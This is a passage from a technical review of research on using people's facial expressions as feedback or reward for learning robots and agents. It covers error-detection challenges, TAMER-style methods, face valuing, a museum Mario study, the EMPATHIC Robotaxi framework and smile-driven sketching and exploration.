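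Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, released measurements of the face, voice and posture of 23 employees who did well-being exercises with a robot coach at their workplace over four weeks. The researchers describe their baselines as only slightly above chance. Their detector for robot mistakes was right 71% of the time, but always answering "no mistake" would have been right 83% of the time, because mistakes took up 17% of the test recordings.

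For the second competition, Cao and colleagues used 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The baseline used speech as well as the face, and detected 39.54% of the robots' errors in the test recordings. It also raised 163 false alarms over 20 sessions, or about eight per session. The scoring was generous because any overlap between an alarm and an error counted as a detection. The organisers had also adjusted the alarm threshold after seeing test results.

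The third competition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), provided raw webcam video of 45 people watching 40 videos of failures and six videos without a failure. On nine new people, the baseline had a *balanced accuracy* of 50.4%. This is the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on uneventful videos, so 50% is chance. The baseline mostly answered "failure", which was correct for 87% of the clips. Three teams beat at least one of the organisers' baselines, but the paper does not give their scores. The baselines are meant as starting points, so they underestimate what is possible.

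A detector that is right two times out of three would be difficult to use, because most of what a robot does isn't a mistake, so most of the alarms would be false. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 65% of failures and 65% of ordinary moments, and the robot fails in one moment out of 20. In 1,000 moments, it would catch about 33 of the 50 failures and raise false alarms on about 333 of the 950 ordinary moments. Only one alarm in 11 would be real. With 85% accuracy, nearly one alarm in four would be real.

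### Reactions change with experience

Liu and colleagues found that people's reactions to a robot's successive failures began with confusion and grew into visible frustration, with pursed lips, raised eyebrows and an impatient tone of voice. Their model, when trained on a person's reactions to the first error, was only 74% accurate on reactions to later ones.

In the hallway, 13 interactions included more than one error. Customers stepped in to help the robot in nine of these, and in six they disengaged, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. Some errors had consequences that the robot did not correct. For example, it might drop a coffee capsule, still make the motion of inserting it, and then brew hot water. Of 22 such errors, 14 led to further reactions, and in nine cases these became more explicit. One customer first said "Oh no" and later explained the problem aloud.

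Other recordings suggest that people become less expressive over time. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two datasets of people interacting with robots. In the first, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot, which sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. The summed strength of all the action units, a rough measure of expressiveness, was significantly higher during the robot's visits in games three and four than in games five and six. But in the last two games the robot came over only once, after it had cleared its own side, so some of the difference may come from how it helped.

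The second dataset has 40 people posing for a robot photographer that told jokes, asked them to smile and moved about. Their expressiveness fell slightly over the session but rose during the four actions before each photograph. These results suggest that people become modestly less expressive with familiarity, but not that their faces generally become expressionless.

The two trends are compatible if people get used to a robot's ordinary behaviour but lose patience with a fault that it keeps repeating. Either trend would mislead an agent that always interprets an expression the same way. If an observer grimaces less because she has stopped expecting anything better, the agent might infer that its behaviour has improved. Candon and colleagues recommend that models account for the interaction's history, and point to COACH as a similar approach for explicit feedback.

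### Something wrong, good or bad, and how bad

An agent could use a person's face to judge whether something went wrong, whether an event was good or bad, or how good or bad it was. Researchers often describe all this work as detecting errors, but a reward requires at least the second judgment, and usually the third.

| What the agent wants to know | Person it has trained on | New person |
|---|---|---|
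| Did something go wrong? | 79–85% accuracy in *Why the face?* | 61–66% accuracy in *Why the face?*; chance level for the baseline in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* |
| Was it good or bad? | As accurate as human judges in one study of a robot learning names | Slightly above chance, for expected outcomes only |
| How good or bad was it? | Not tested | Not tested |

The strongest evidence is for detecting that something went wrong, but detectors may only be picking up that the viewer reacted to something. The video studies compare failures with uneventful scenes and never with striking successes, so they can't rule this out. In the hallway study, three of the seven returning customers reacted when the robot did something correctly that it had got wrong on an earlier visit. One leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. Leaning in and smiling were also among the most common reactions to errors, so only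 the thumbs up clearly distinguished this response from a reaction to an error.

The best evidence that people's faces can reveal whether an agent succeeded or failed comes from a project that Crivelli and Fridlund describe, in which people taught a robot the names of objects. A camera recorded their faces when the robot identified an object correctly and when it made a mistake. Software fitted to each person's face could then tell successes from failures as accurately as people could on average. However, the participants had a reason to show the robot what they thought because they were teaching it, and the software had already been fitted to their faces.

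The closest test on new people is the other half of the 2026 competition. Twenty-nine people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The baseline estimated each prediction from about two seconds of footage of the person's face. Given one clip of someone who expected a bad ending and one of someone who expected a good ending, it would rank them correctly about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. This also tests expectations, which may look different on a face from judgements of something that has already happened.

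None of these studies tests whether a face shows how bad an error is, and Cao and colleagues leave severity to future competitions. The strength of an action unit measures how far a muscle moved, and the surprise experiment suggests that this depends partly on who else is in the room. Liu and colleagues distinguished reactions to the first, second and third errors with 90% accuracy, but this measures the order of the errors, not their severity, and the result has the same problem with shuffled frames.

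A new person's face currently gives an agent weak evidence that something has happened. That might be enough for a robot to pause and check its log, or to ask, but not to assign rewards of +2 to one event and −1 to another.

### What a face leaves out

A recording of a face doesn't show what the person was reacting to. Customers in the hallway smiled at the robot, at each other, at people walking past and at their phones. In groups, one person's reaction often set off someone else's, so a single event unrelated to the robot could produce two smiles. Stiber and colleagues suggest combining reactions with information about the scene, and giving more weight to reactions that several people share. This would help with passers-by, but not when a group laughs at a joke.

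A face also cannot reveal an error that nobody noticed. Cao and colleagues found that people did not react to every mistake their robots made. Some mistakes also become apparent only later. One hallway customer said "hmm hot water" when the drink arrived, although the mistake must have happened before or during brewing. If the sorting arm puts a can in the bin and cracks the bin's base without the observer noticing, she will look just as satisfied as if it had done no damage, and the agent would take her expression as evidence in favour of what it did.

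*Expression Authenticity* also points out that people can suppress emotions they feel and show emotions they don't, and that others are poor at telling the difference. A blank face is as ambiguous as a feedback button that nobody has pressed, and a polite smile can be worse because it looks like approval.

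## Deliberate facial expressions in place of button presses

A polite smile is less of a problem if the trainer has agreed beforehand that smiling means "good". She can then use her face like a pair of buttons, smiling at what she likes and frowning at what she doesn't. The agent only has to recognise the expressions she makes on purpose, not infer her feelings from her face, which psychologists doubt anyone can do reliably. Her hands stay free, and researchers have hoped she will find this less tiresome than pressing keys, which trainers do less often as a session goes on.

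### A fixed number for each expression

The simplest way to use these expressions is to give each one a number in advance. In the doctoral thesis *Affect and Learning*, Broekens (2007) had a person watch a simulated robot while a program analysed the person's face in real time. According to Li and colleagues, the program converted each expression to a preset number and added it to the task reward, and nine stickers on the face made the expressions easier to recognise. The robot learned significantly faster than one that got only the task reward. The thesis also includes experiments without a human observer, and Broekens concludes more cautiously from the work as a whole that emotional signals help learning "in some cases".

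Arakawa and colleagues used a similar table to teach a small wheeled robot to find its way through a physical maze. A neural network sorted the observer's expression into one of eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. Neutral and surprised faces had no number, so presumably the robot ignored them. The network got the sign of the feedback wrong about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned the maze. Arakawa and colleagues show this in a video but don't compare the robot with one that learned without the faces, so it isn't clear how much the faces helped.

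If the errors were random, it isn't surprising that the robot could cope with 15% of them. When a trainer smiles every time the robot makes a certain turn, the average feedback for that turn is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 instead of 1. A turn that always gets a frown averages −0.7 instead of −1. The gap is smaller, but the turn the trainer smiles at still scores higher.

Errors in the table itself, such as counting an exasperated smile as praise, don't average out. A fixed table is correct only if an expression means the same thing for every person and every occasion, and refers to what the agent has just done. It also counts a faint smile and a broad grin as equally strong praise. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, argue that robots need to interpret emotion separately for each user because people differ in how they express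 themselves.

Telling the trainer what the table contains makes the first of these assumptions much safer, because she can adapt her expressions to it. The table then works more like a list of commands than a theory of emotion. But she still has to avoid smiling at anything else.

Li and colleagues also describe several robots that applied preset formulas to people's spontaneous expressions. One tutored 34 preschool children over two months, and its reward was a weighted sum of how pleased and how engaged each child looked. A chess companion, tested with 40 children, was rewarded for the change in a child's apparent mood after the robot tried to be supportive. Measuring the change keeps a child who is always cheerful from rewarding everything the robot does. Other researchers rewarded robots for making their audience laugh and smile. A fixed formula is easier to justify for a joke-telling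 robot, whose task is to amuse people, than for a robot in a maze, where a smile is useful only as evidence of whether the robot took the right turn.

### Simulating late and missing feedback

Most of the evidence for DQN-TAMER, the algorithm behind the maze robot, comes from simulated observers who had no faces. It pairs TAMER with a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that estimates the long-term task reward with a neural network, and picks the action with the highest value of

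α_q Q̂(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

Q̂ is the predicted task reward and Ĥ is the predicted human feedback. Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so the observer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps. Poole and Lee classify this as action biasing. In Knox and Stone's tests, action biasing did better than adding the human signal to the reward, which is what Broekens did.

In the simulations, an agent had to reach a goal five squares away in an 8-by-8 maze. The observer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time, and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent had no access to these probabilities and treated all three delays as equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues also varied how often the observer responded, and in some tests the feedback stopped after 30 episodes. They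 averaged the results over 30 runs.

A DQN that added immediate feedback to its reward learned faster than one without feedback, but delayed feedback removed this advantage. Less frequent feedback slowed every method and affected Deep TAMER most, because it had no other source of information. When the feedback stopped, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward. DQN-TAMER also did best in a second task, in which a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger.

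Poole and Lee describe the improvement over the other methods as slight, and doubt that the simulated feedback resembles what people would give. The simulated observer had neither the positive bias nor the shifting standards of human trainers. It also measured distance in squares across and down, ignoring walls, so it would have punished an agent for taking a necessary detour. These experiments show that an agent with a task reward can cope with losing its observer, but nobody tested what happens when a real person smiles late or not at all.

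### Learning which faces predict a button press

An agent can also learn for itself what a person's expressions mean. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) gave the user a single button for disapproval and let the agent learn which faces tended to come before a press. The researchers were interested in prosthetic arms, whose users would find constant explicit feedback demanding.

The experiment used a simulated grasping task. At the start of each attempt, an object appeared and the agent chose one of several grips. It then had to move forward a fixed number of steps to grasp the object. The user decided which grip was right for each object and pressed the button if the agent chose a different one. A press gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start, where it could change its grip. Every other step earned 0, including the last one.

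The face-valuing agent received only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, updated ten times a second. It had no information about the object or its own grip. It used Sarsa(λ) without discounting, so the value of an action was −5 times the expected number of later button presses. Suppose moving forward leads to two presses on average when the user frowns and none when she smiles. The values are then −10 and 0, so the agent should move forward only when she smiles.

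The agent learned to keep switching grips until the user gave what Veeriah and colleagues call a "go ahead" expression, and then to move towards the object. Finishing earned no reward, so an agent that switched grips forever would have scored as well as a perfect one, unless the user pressed the button to punish the delay.

A comparison agent received the identity of the object and the grip but no information about the user's face. With only two grips, it did better than the face-valuing agent because it could quickly learn the right combinations from button presses. The face-valuing agent did better when there were more combinations to learn. In the hardest test, with five grips and a new object on each of 15 attempts, the comparison agent needed an average of 623.6 presses over five runs, while the face-valuing agent needed 137.4, or about nine per object.

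The test with new objects was close to impossible for the comparison agent. It knew each object only by an identity number, so nothing it learned about one object could help it with the next. In the example Veeriah and colleagues illustrate, the right grip was as wide as the object. An agent that could measure the object might have learned this rule and eventually needed no feedback.

The face-valuing agent, by contrast, treated the user's face as the state and learned how to respond to her expressions, not which grip suits which object. This let it handle a new object immediately, but someone had to watch and approve every grasp. Unlike a TAMER agent, it could not carry on alone after its trainer left.

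All the results came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers asked to be as expressive as possible. The user was supposed to show pleasure and displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions. The user wasn't told which agent was running but could probably guess, since only one agent waited for a smile. Veeriah and colleagues call the results preliminary. They expected people to react more expressively to a physical robot, but didn't test this.

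Because the agent learns what each expression means, the user doesn't have to follow a preset table of expressions and their meanings. Someone who rarely smiles could raise her eyebrows to approve, as long as she did so consistently. But an agent trained on her face might have to relearn the meanings for another person.

### Training Mario in a museum

Li and colleagues tested whether software could interpret the faces of people it had never seen. The 561 visitors who trained Mario were aged 6 to 72. They came in groups of up to four, mostly families or friends, and each person trained a separate agent for up to 15 minutes. They sat at separate tables, facing away from one another, with a camera on each screen. The researchers excluded 63 people, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions, pressing keys at random or interrupting their relatives.

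The researchers randomly assigned the visitors to four conditions. In the control condition, visitors trained Mario with two keys. In the facial expression condition, the researchers told them that happy and sad faces would also count as positive and negative feedback. In the competitive condition, a leaderboard showed how each person's agent compared with the others in the group. The last condition had both the leaderboard and the instructions about faces.

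Mario learned only from the key presses in all four conditions, because interpreting faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum. The researchers analysed the videos afterwards, measuring how much 512 points on each face moved in the two seconds around each key press. People who were told that their expressions counted moved their mouths more, and competition increased movement across almost the whole face.

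The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from each two-second clip which key the person had pressed. One part of the network processed individual frames, and another tracked how the face changed from one frame to the next. The dataset had about 107,000 clips of positive presses and 100,000 of negative ones. The researchers tested the network only on people who were not in its training data.

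| Condition | People | Positive presses identified | Negative presses identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Competition | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Both | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing was right 50% or 51% of the time. The 66% accuracy in the control condition is similar to the results for new people's reactions to failures in *Why the face?*, even though the museum software had to distinguish good from bad rather than failures from moments when nothing in particular happened. A trainer who is about to press a key has already made up her mind, which may make her face easier to interpret than an observer's.

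Competition improved accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 for telling people that their faces counted. This could be because people who care about the outcome show their judgements more clearly. But a player who has just seen Mario die may be reacting to her place in the family ranking, and the death would also make her press the negative key. The software could then predict the key correctly without detecting any judgement of what Mario did.

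### Replacing the keys with predictions

Li and colleagues then checked whether the predictions were good enough to train an agent. They replayed each visitor's recorded session to new agents, changing only the feedback. One agent got the original key presses, including their strength, which depended on how many presses there were and how much credit each step received. Another got only the sign of this feedback, +1 or −1. A third got the sign that the network predicted from the face, and a fourth got random signs. Every 200 steps, they tested each agent on 20 games.

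In the first three conditions, agents trained on predicted feedback did only a little better than those trained on random feedback. With both competition and instructions, agents trained on predicted feedback scored around 10, compared with around 20 for those trained on the true signs. Finishing a level earns 100 points and dying loses 10, so most games in both groups must have ended before Mario completed a level. One of the researchers had earlier used TAMER to train an agent that scored 120 after 12 attempts at the first level.

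It is odd that 78% accuracy worked so much better than 73%. If the errors were random, an action that the trainer always praised would receive average feedback of 0.56 at 78% accuracy and 0.46 at 73%. Either should be enough to rank it above an action that she always punished. Li and colleagues point out that the timing of the correct predictions within the session also matters. The errors may also have been concentrated in certain trainers. If the software consistently misread one trainer's face, her agent would learn the opposite of what she wanted, however accurate the software was on average.

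Discarding the strength of the feedback also hurt performance. Scores fell partway through training in every condition, when visitors moved on from running to goals such as mushrooms. Agents that received the original key presses recovered, but those that received only the sign of each press, positive or negative, did not. So even software that predicted every sign correctly would have produced a worse agent than the key presses did. Li and colleagues suggest predicting the amount of feedback instead of just its sign. That would require faces to show how good or bad an action was, which none of the studies of reactions to robot errors tested.

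The replay also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, since every clip came from a moment when the person had pressed a key. Without keys, the software would have to find these moments in a video that mostly shows someone watching a game. This network could only classify clips as positive or negative, so it would have treated unrelated expressions, such as a yawn, as feedback.

The agent's experiences also came from the original session, in which another agent had learned from the real keys. When the predicted feedback taught the new agent a bad habit, it didn't act on that habit during training, so the trainer couldn't see it and object. In a live session she might have corrected the mistake, or the agent might have reached situations where her face was harder to interpret. Li and colleagues considered a live test too expensive while so many problems remained. The experiment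 therefore shows that faces contained some usable information about which key people pressed, but it doesn't show that a trainer could teach the Mario agent through facial expressions in a live session.

### The work of making faces

Researchers turned to facial expressions partly to spare people the effort of giving explicit feedback. Asking people to exaggerate their expressions makes the software more accurate, but it also turns the expressions into explicit feedback. A trainer who has to remember to smile at each good move is doing much the same job as one who presses a key, but the signal is less reliable. Even in the best museum condition, the software guessed the wrong key for 22% of clips, while the people in Loftin and colleagues' experiments pressed the wrong button an estimated 3% to 9% of the time.

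Li and colleagues gave visitors no practice session because they worried that people would get tired of making faces. They also predicted that this extra task would distract people from the keys and lead to worse agents, but people told to use their faces pressed the keys about as often as the others. Because the researchers analysed only the moments around a key press, the study can't show whether people would keep smiling at an agent after they stopped pressing keys.

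Competition made faces easier to interpret without asking anyone to perform, but a person at home with a robot usually has no rivals. In the control condition, with neither competition nor instructions to perform, accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than in the best condition. A trainer with a free hand would do better to use buttons, so deliberate expressions make most sense for people who can't easily press them, such as the prosthetic arm users Veeriah and colleagues had in mind.

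## Decoding reward from reactions not meant as feedback

When an observer isn't trying to teach, her expressions have no agreed meaning. She may frown because the robot has just cost her money, or because she is thinking about something unrelated. The museum visitors who trained Mario also pressed keys, which showed what feedback each facial expression went with. An agent that has only an observer's reactions needs another way to interpret them, and Cui and colleagues proposed one in the EMPATHIC framework.

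### A reward function inside the observer

Cui and colleagues start from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and replace its reward function with three new elements:

- Rᴴ, the reward function of the human observer, which the agent never sees;
- Xᴴ, the set of observations a sensor might make of her, such as frames of video;
- Ξ, the probability of each observation x, given what the agent has done so far and what the observer wants.

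In symbols, the last of these is Ξ(x | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, Rᴴ). The agent aims to maximize its return under Rᴴ, which it must infer from the observations alone.

The problem resembles a *partially observable* decision problem, in which an agent has to infer a hidden state, such as the other players' cards in poker. The agent may see the table and the cans clearly, but it doesn't know which outcome the observer prefers.

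Ξ depends on the whole run because people react to more than the latest action. The observer may wince at a grasp she expected, or sigh only at the third mistake. Her reactions also depend on how she thinks the task works and what she has come to expect of the agent. Cui and colleagues therefore widen the state to include anything that affects her reactions, which in a real room would include distractions such as her phone.

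An agent that knows nothing about Ξ can't solve this problem from reactions alone. If a person frowns whenever the agent picks up something other than a can, she may want the cans and be showing disapproval, or she may want the cans left on the table and be showing approval. The video would be the same in both cases, so the agent needs outside information about what reactions mean. Cui and colleagues get it from labelled examples, though other researchers have tried to do without them.

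### Paying people to care

EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent perform a task whose reward the researchers already know, and a program learns to predict that reward from recordings of the viewers' reactions. Cui and colleagues call the learned function a *reaction mapping*. In the second, someone watches an agent whose reward is unknown or rarely available, and the mapping estimates that reward from the person's reactions.

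The reaction mapping's only input is data about the person, so the same mapping could in principle be used for both a taxi game and a sorting robot arm. TAMER's model Ĥ(s,a) predicts approval for particular actions in particular states, so it is useless in a different game.

The labels in the first stage are correct only if the observers want what the task rewards. If someone enjoys watching crashes, a recording of her delight will be labeled as a bad event. Cui and colleagues therefore tied the observers' pay to the agent's earnings. They also didn't ask the observers to teach the agent, because they wanted reactions that people produce anyway.

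The training task was Robotaxi, a game on an 8-by-8 grid. A bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Every other step scored 0. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes.

Participants started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each episode. After every episode, the researchers added or removed chips according to the taxi's score, and participants exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end. They could choose which taxi to lease, but the choice only changed its appearance. Cui and colleagues hoped that choosing a taxi and handling the chips would make people care more about the result. Each participant first drove the taxi in a practice session, so that later reactions would not reflect confusion about the rules.

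The taxi was deliberately unreliable. It picked one of the three kinds of object at random and drove towards it, so it spent much of its time heading for roadblocks and parked cars. At every step it had a 10% chance of picking a target again, because the researchers guessed that people would react more if the taxi seemed to have a plan and then abandoned it.

### From video to reward

The software converts a recording into a prediction in five steps.

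1. OpenFace measures the action units and the position of the head in each of 30 frames a second.
2. The program subtracts a running average from the head position, which leaves only its movements. It then measures how quickly the head has been moving back and forth over the last 50 frames, so that nods and shakes stand out.
3. It combines neighbouring frames into one, keeping the highest value of each measurement. A brief twitch of the brow therefore isn't averaged away.
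4. It collects a window of these combined frames around an event.
5. A neural network processes the face and head measurements separately at first, then together, and gives a probability for each of the three rewards: +6, −1 and −5.

The researchers used an automatic search to choose how far the window extended before and after the event. People often began to react before the event, but the best window contained only the combined frame at the event and the 12 that followed. Either the early reactions added little, or 17 people were too few for the network to learn how to use them. The agent has to wait for the window to end before it gets a prediction.

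With so little data, the network could easily have memorised the participants. Cui and colleagues gave it an extra job to discourage this. Two of them had gone through the videos without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll, along with whether the reaction looked positive, negative or neutral. The network had to predict these marks as well as the reward. With the weights that the search selected, it learned by minimising

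L = −log p(correct reward) − 2 log p(correct sign) + ‖a − o‖

Here a stands for the marks and o for the network's predictions of them. The middle term groups the two penalties together as "bad". Suppose the taxi has hit a parked car and the network gives −5 a probability of 0.3. The middle term is small if most of the remaining probability goes to −1, because the network has still predicted something bad, and much larger if most of it goes to +6.

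The grouping suited the data because people's reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 were hard to tell apart. People tended to frown after bad events and nod after good ones, typically about a second and a half later, but no single gesture clearly distinguished a small loss from a large one.

### Six possible rankings

A single prediction is too unreliable to act on, so the agent combines many of them. It knows that passengers, roadblocks and parked cars are worth +6, −1 and −5 in some order, but not which is which. That leaves six possible rankings. Let m be a ranking, q the event that just happened and x the observer's reaction. Cui and colleagues update the agent's belief with

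P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi picks up a passenger, and from the observer's face the mapping assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reward of +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the probabilities for the same three rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For each event, the agent multiplies its belief in each ranking by the probability of the reward that the ranking assigns to that object, then rescales the six results to add up to 1.

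| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Before | After the passenger | After the parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The first row is the correct ranking. Its probability has only doubled, but it would reach 0.86 after five such pairs of events. As with Policy Shaping, though, consistent errors don't average out, so if an observer always smiles when she loses money, the agent will become confident in a wrong ranking.

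The agent is already told when it has hit something, what kind of object it was, and what the three possible rewards are. It only has to use the observer's face to infer which of the six possible ways to match rewards to objects is correct. The sorting arm in a home would first have to work out which events she cares about.

Cui and colleagues also tested how an agent with a strong initial belief about the reward ranking learns from recorded reactions. They tried six initial beliefs, and the agent eventually settled on the right ranking in four cases. The hardest belief to correct was 90% confidence in the ranking that swapped only the two penalties, which fits the difficulty of telling small losses from large ones.

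### Can anyone read these faces?

Before training the network, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched part of an episode from each of the 17 participants, with coloured blocks hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three colours by reward. They scored the rankings with *Kendall's τ*, which compares every pair of objects and ranges from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to 1 (every pair in the right order), with guessing averaging 0.

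The authors averaged 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.078). The best author scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, and only that result remained significant after correcting for testing six people. Another author scored −0.176, worse than guessing. The faces therefore contained usable information, but most of the authors couldn't extract much of it even after studying them closely.

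The network's first test used one episode from each participant, held out from training. Its rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024), and they still were without the extra task of predicting gestures (p = 0.0207). In a separate test on the episodes the authors had watched, the network mostly did badly with the participants the authors had found difficult. Those people may have shown less on their faces, in which case a better network would not help much.

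In a second test, the agent learned live from people whose faces were new to the network. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited ten friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. Each friend watched one episode while the taxi updated its beliefs and drove according to the most likely ranking. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than a random policy would, and in eight the difference was significant.

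Seven sessions ended with the agent favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so guessing would produce this result about one time in three. The agent had become confident in only three sessions. The friends were unpaid and had no practice drive, which probably made their faces less informative, though friends of the researchers may also have watched more attentively than strangers would. Cui and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

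The third test applied the mapping to the can-sorting arm, using 14 of the original participants. A single delivery takes many seconds, too long for the window, so the researchers retrained the network to classify only good or bad. They averaged its output over each run and then across participants, and ranked the eight runs by the result. The ranking agreed well with the true returns (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034), and the arm handled a can in each of the three highest-scoring runs.

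This shows that a mapping can carry over to a new task, which no TAMER model could do. The result doesn't cover a new task and a new person at once, because the network had already trained on these participants' faces. The ranking also pooled all participants' reactions to each run, while a household robot may have only one person's face to learn from.

In all three tests, the observer had nothing to do except watch the agent. Cui and colleagues say the natural next step is to study people busy with their own tasks, where the agent must also infer whether a reaction is related to its behavior. The Space Invaders recordings that Candon and colleagues published could help, because the players controlled their own spaceships and also pressed keys to rate the robot. Researchers can use them to check whether a distracted person's facial expressions match her explicit feedback.

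### Reward, but not advantage

Robotaxi gives a reward as soon as the taxi touches an object, and few actions have lasting consequences. Many real mistakes do harm only later, and EMPATHIC has not been tested on them. Cui and colleagues tried to train the network to predict quantities that take the future into account, including Q-values, the advantage of each action, whether the action was the best available, and how surprising it was. But on new data, the network never predicted any of these better than always guessing the average would.

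This doesn't mean that faces reflect reward rather than advantage, so the dispute between TAMER and COACH remains open for spontaneous reactions. Advantage can change sharply from one step to the next while a face barely changes, so the network received nearly identical inputs with different labels. Rewards were easier to predict because the taxi usually took several steps between one object and the next. An observer may well smile because the taxi did better than she expected, but in this game that usually happened when the taxi picked up a passenger, which also earned the most points.

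### Learning to draw what people smile at

The timing problem almost disappears when a viewer sees one drawing at a time on a screen. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary et al., 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses.

Sketch RNN starts from a random list of 128 numbers, called a latent vector, and turns it into a series of pen strokes. Nearby vectors give similar drawings. Jaques and colleagues left the drawing program alone and changed which vectors went into it:

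1. They showed 334 sketches to 28 people through a web page and recorded their expressions with a webcam. They measured each expression against that person's average, since some people look more cheerful than others at rest.
2. One network learned to predict the expressions from the vector behind the sketch.
3. A second network learned to adjust a random vector so that the first would predict more smiling and less frowning.

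The researchers chose which expressions to reward by checking them against explicit ratings. In a pilot study with seven people and 30 sketches, ratings rose with expressions the software labelled "contentment" (correlation 0.58) and "amusement" (0.55). They fell with "concentration" (−0.58) and "sadness" (−0.41), both of which involve frowning. This based the choice of expressions on what people said they liked rather than on a preset table of emotions, although seven people is a small sample.

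The new sketches did better in two blind evaluations. Among 76 new viewers, they produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original program's sketches. The other two expressions also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly. In the second evaluation, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and chose the new version about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

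The second result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on facial expressions. If the program had learned to make people smile without drawing better, they would have had no reason to choose its sketches so often. It apparently learned to draw cats with whiskers and larger, smiling faces, and to avoid drawing rhinoceroses that looked like scribbles.

Individual reactions were much less reliable. One viewer beamed at a drawing that was little more than a scribble. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces on the webcam display. Expressions also drifted as people saw more sketches, with "sadness" rising and "concentration" falling, so the same expression could mean something different later in the session. Averaging over many viewers and sketches presumably removed some of these errors, but a robot that had to respond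 to a single smile could not average them out.

### Smiles as a reason to explore

In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019), Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor wanted a reward that would encourage a vehicle to explore without giving it a specific task. They used the smiles of people who were driving a simulated car themselves, whereas Cui and colleagues' participants and the sketch viewers were reacting to what a machine had done.

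Five people drove around a large maze of walls and ramps for about 11 minutes each, with no instructions except to explore. Software used webcam video to estimate how likely the driver was to be smiling in each frame. A neural network then learned to predict this from the view of the road. Once trained, it could make this prediction for any view without a webcam or a person.

The vehicle already had a policy f that imitated a human driver. At each moment, it considered five steering angles and picked the one with the highest value of

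f(x, a) + γh(x, a)

Here h is the predicted smile for the view in that direction, and γ is a weight, not a discount factor. Zadok and colleagues set γ to 6 after trying several values. This method is close to action biasing, but it uses predicted smiles instead of predicted button presses.

| Policy | Average drive before a crash | Average area covered | Area per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 s | 108 m² | 14.2 m² |
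| Imitation only | 52.9 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² |
| Imitation plus predicted smiles | 79.8 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² |

With the predicted smiles, the car covered 46% more area per drive and had 29% fewer collisions over the whole test than with imitation alone. But it covered slightly less area per second, so the additional exploration came from driving for longer before crashing. This may not matter much for collecting data, and networks trained on the resulting images learned some visual tasks, such as dividing a scene into objects, with about half as many drives.

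It is less clear that smiling was responsible. Drivers may smile more on open stretches of road, and a reward for open road would keep the car away from walls even without any smile data. Training a network on shuffled smiles, or directly on the distance to the nearest wall, would help separate these explanations, but Zadok and colleagues tested neither. They say they weren't trying to model why people smile. Cui and colleagues cite this work among several studies that treat smiles as positive, an assumption that doesn't hold in the Robotaxi recordings.

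### Asking before learning

Later robots have mostly used spontaneous reactions to detect errors, which is easier than learning a reward. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that detects errors this way in real time. If a person's facial movements look like a reaction to an error for more than half of a four-second window, and the arm has moved within the last three seconds, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" An ambiguous remark such as "you missed it" can also trigger the question. If the person replies that nothing is wrong, the robot temporarily becomes less sensitive to facial reactions.

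Twenty-eight people worked with the arm on an assembly task and a packing task, half with this system and half with one that waited for them to report errors. The new system caught every error, but its users could also report errors themselves. In assembly, reactions led to 38.5% of detections, with facial reactions alone leading to about 23%. In packing, where people had less to do while the robot worked, facial reactions led to about 46%. The new system took an average of 9.0 seconds to detect an error in assembly, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other system.

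People didn't seem to mind the false alarms, and some took the questions as a sign that the robot was paying attention. Asking gives the robot an explicit answer, but answering takes the person a little effort each time. The robot in this experiment didn't learn from the answers, beyond adjusting its sensitivity.

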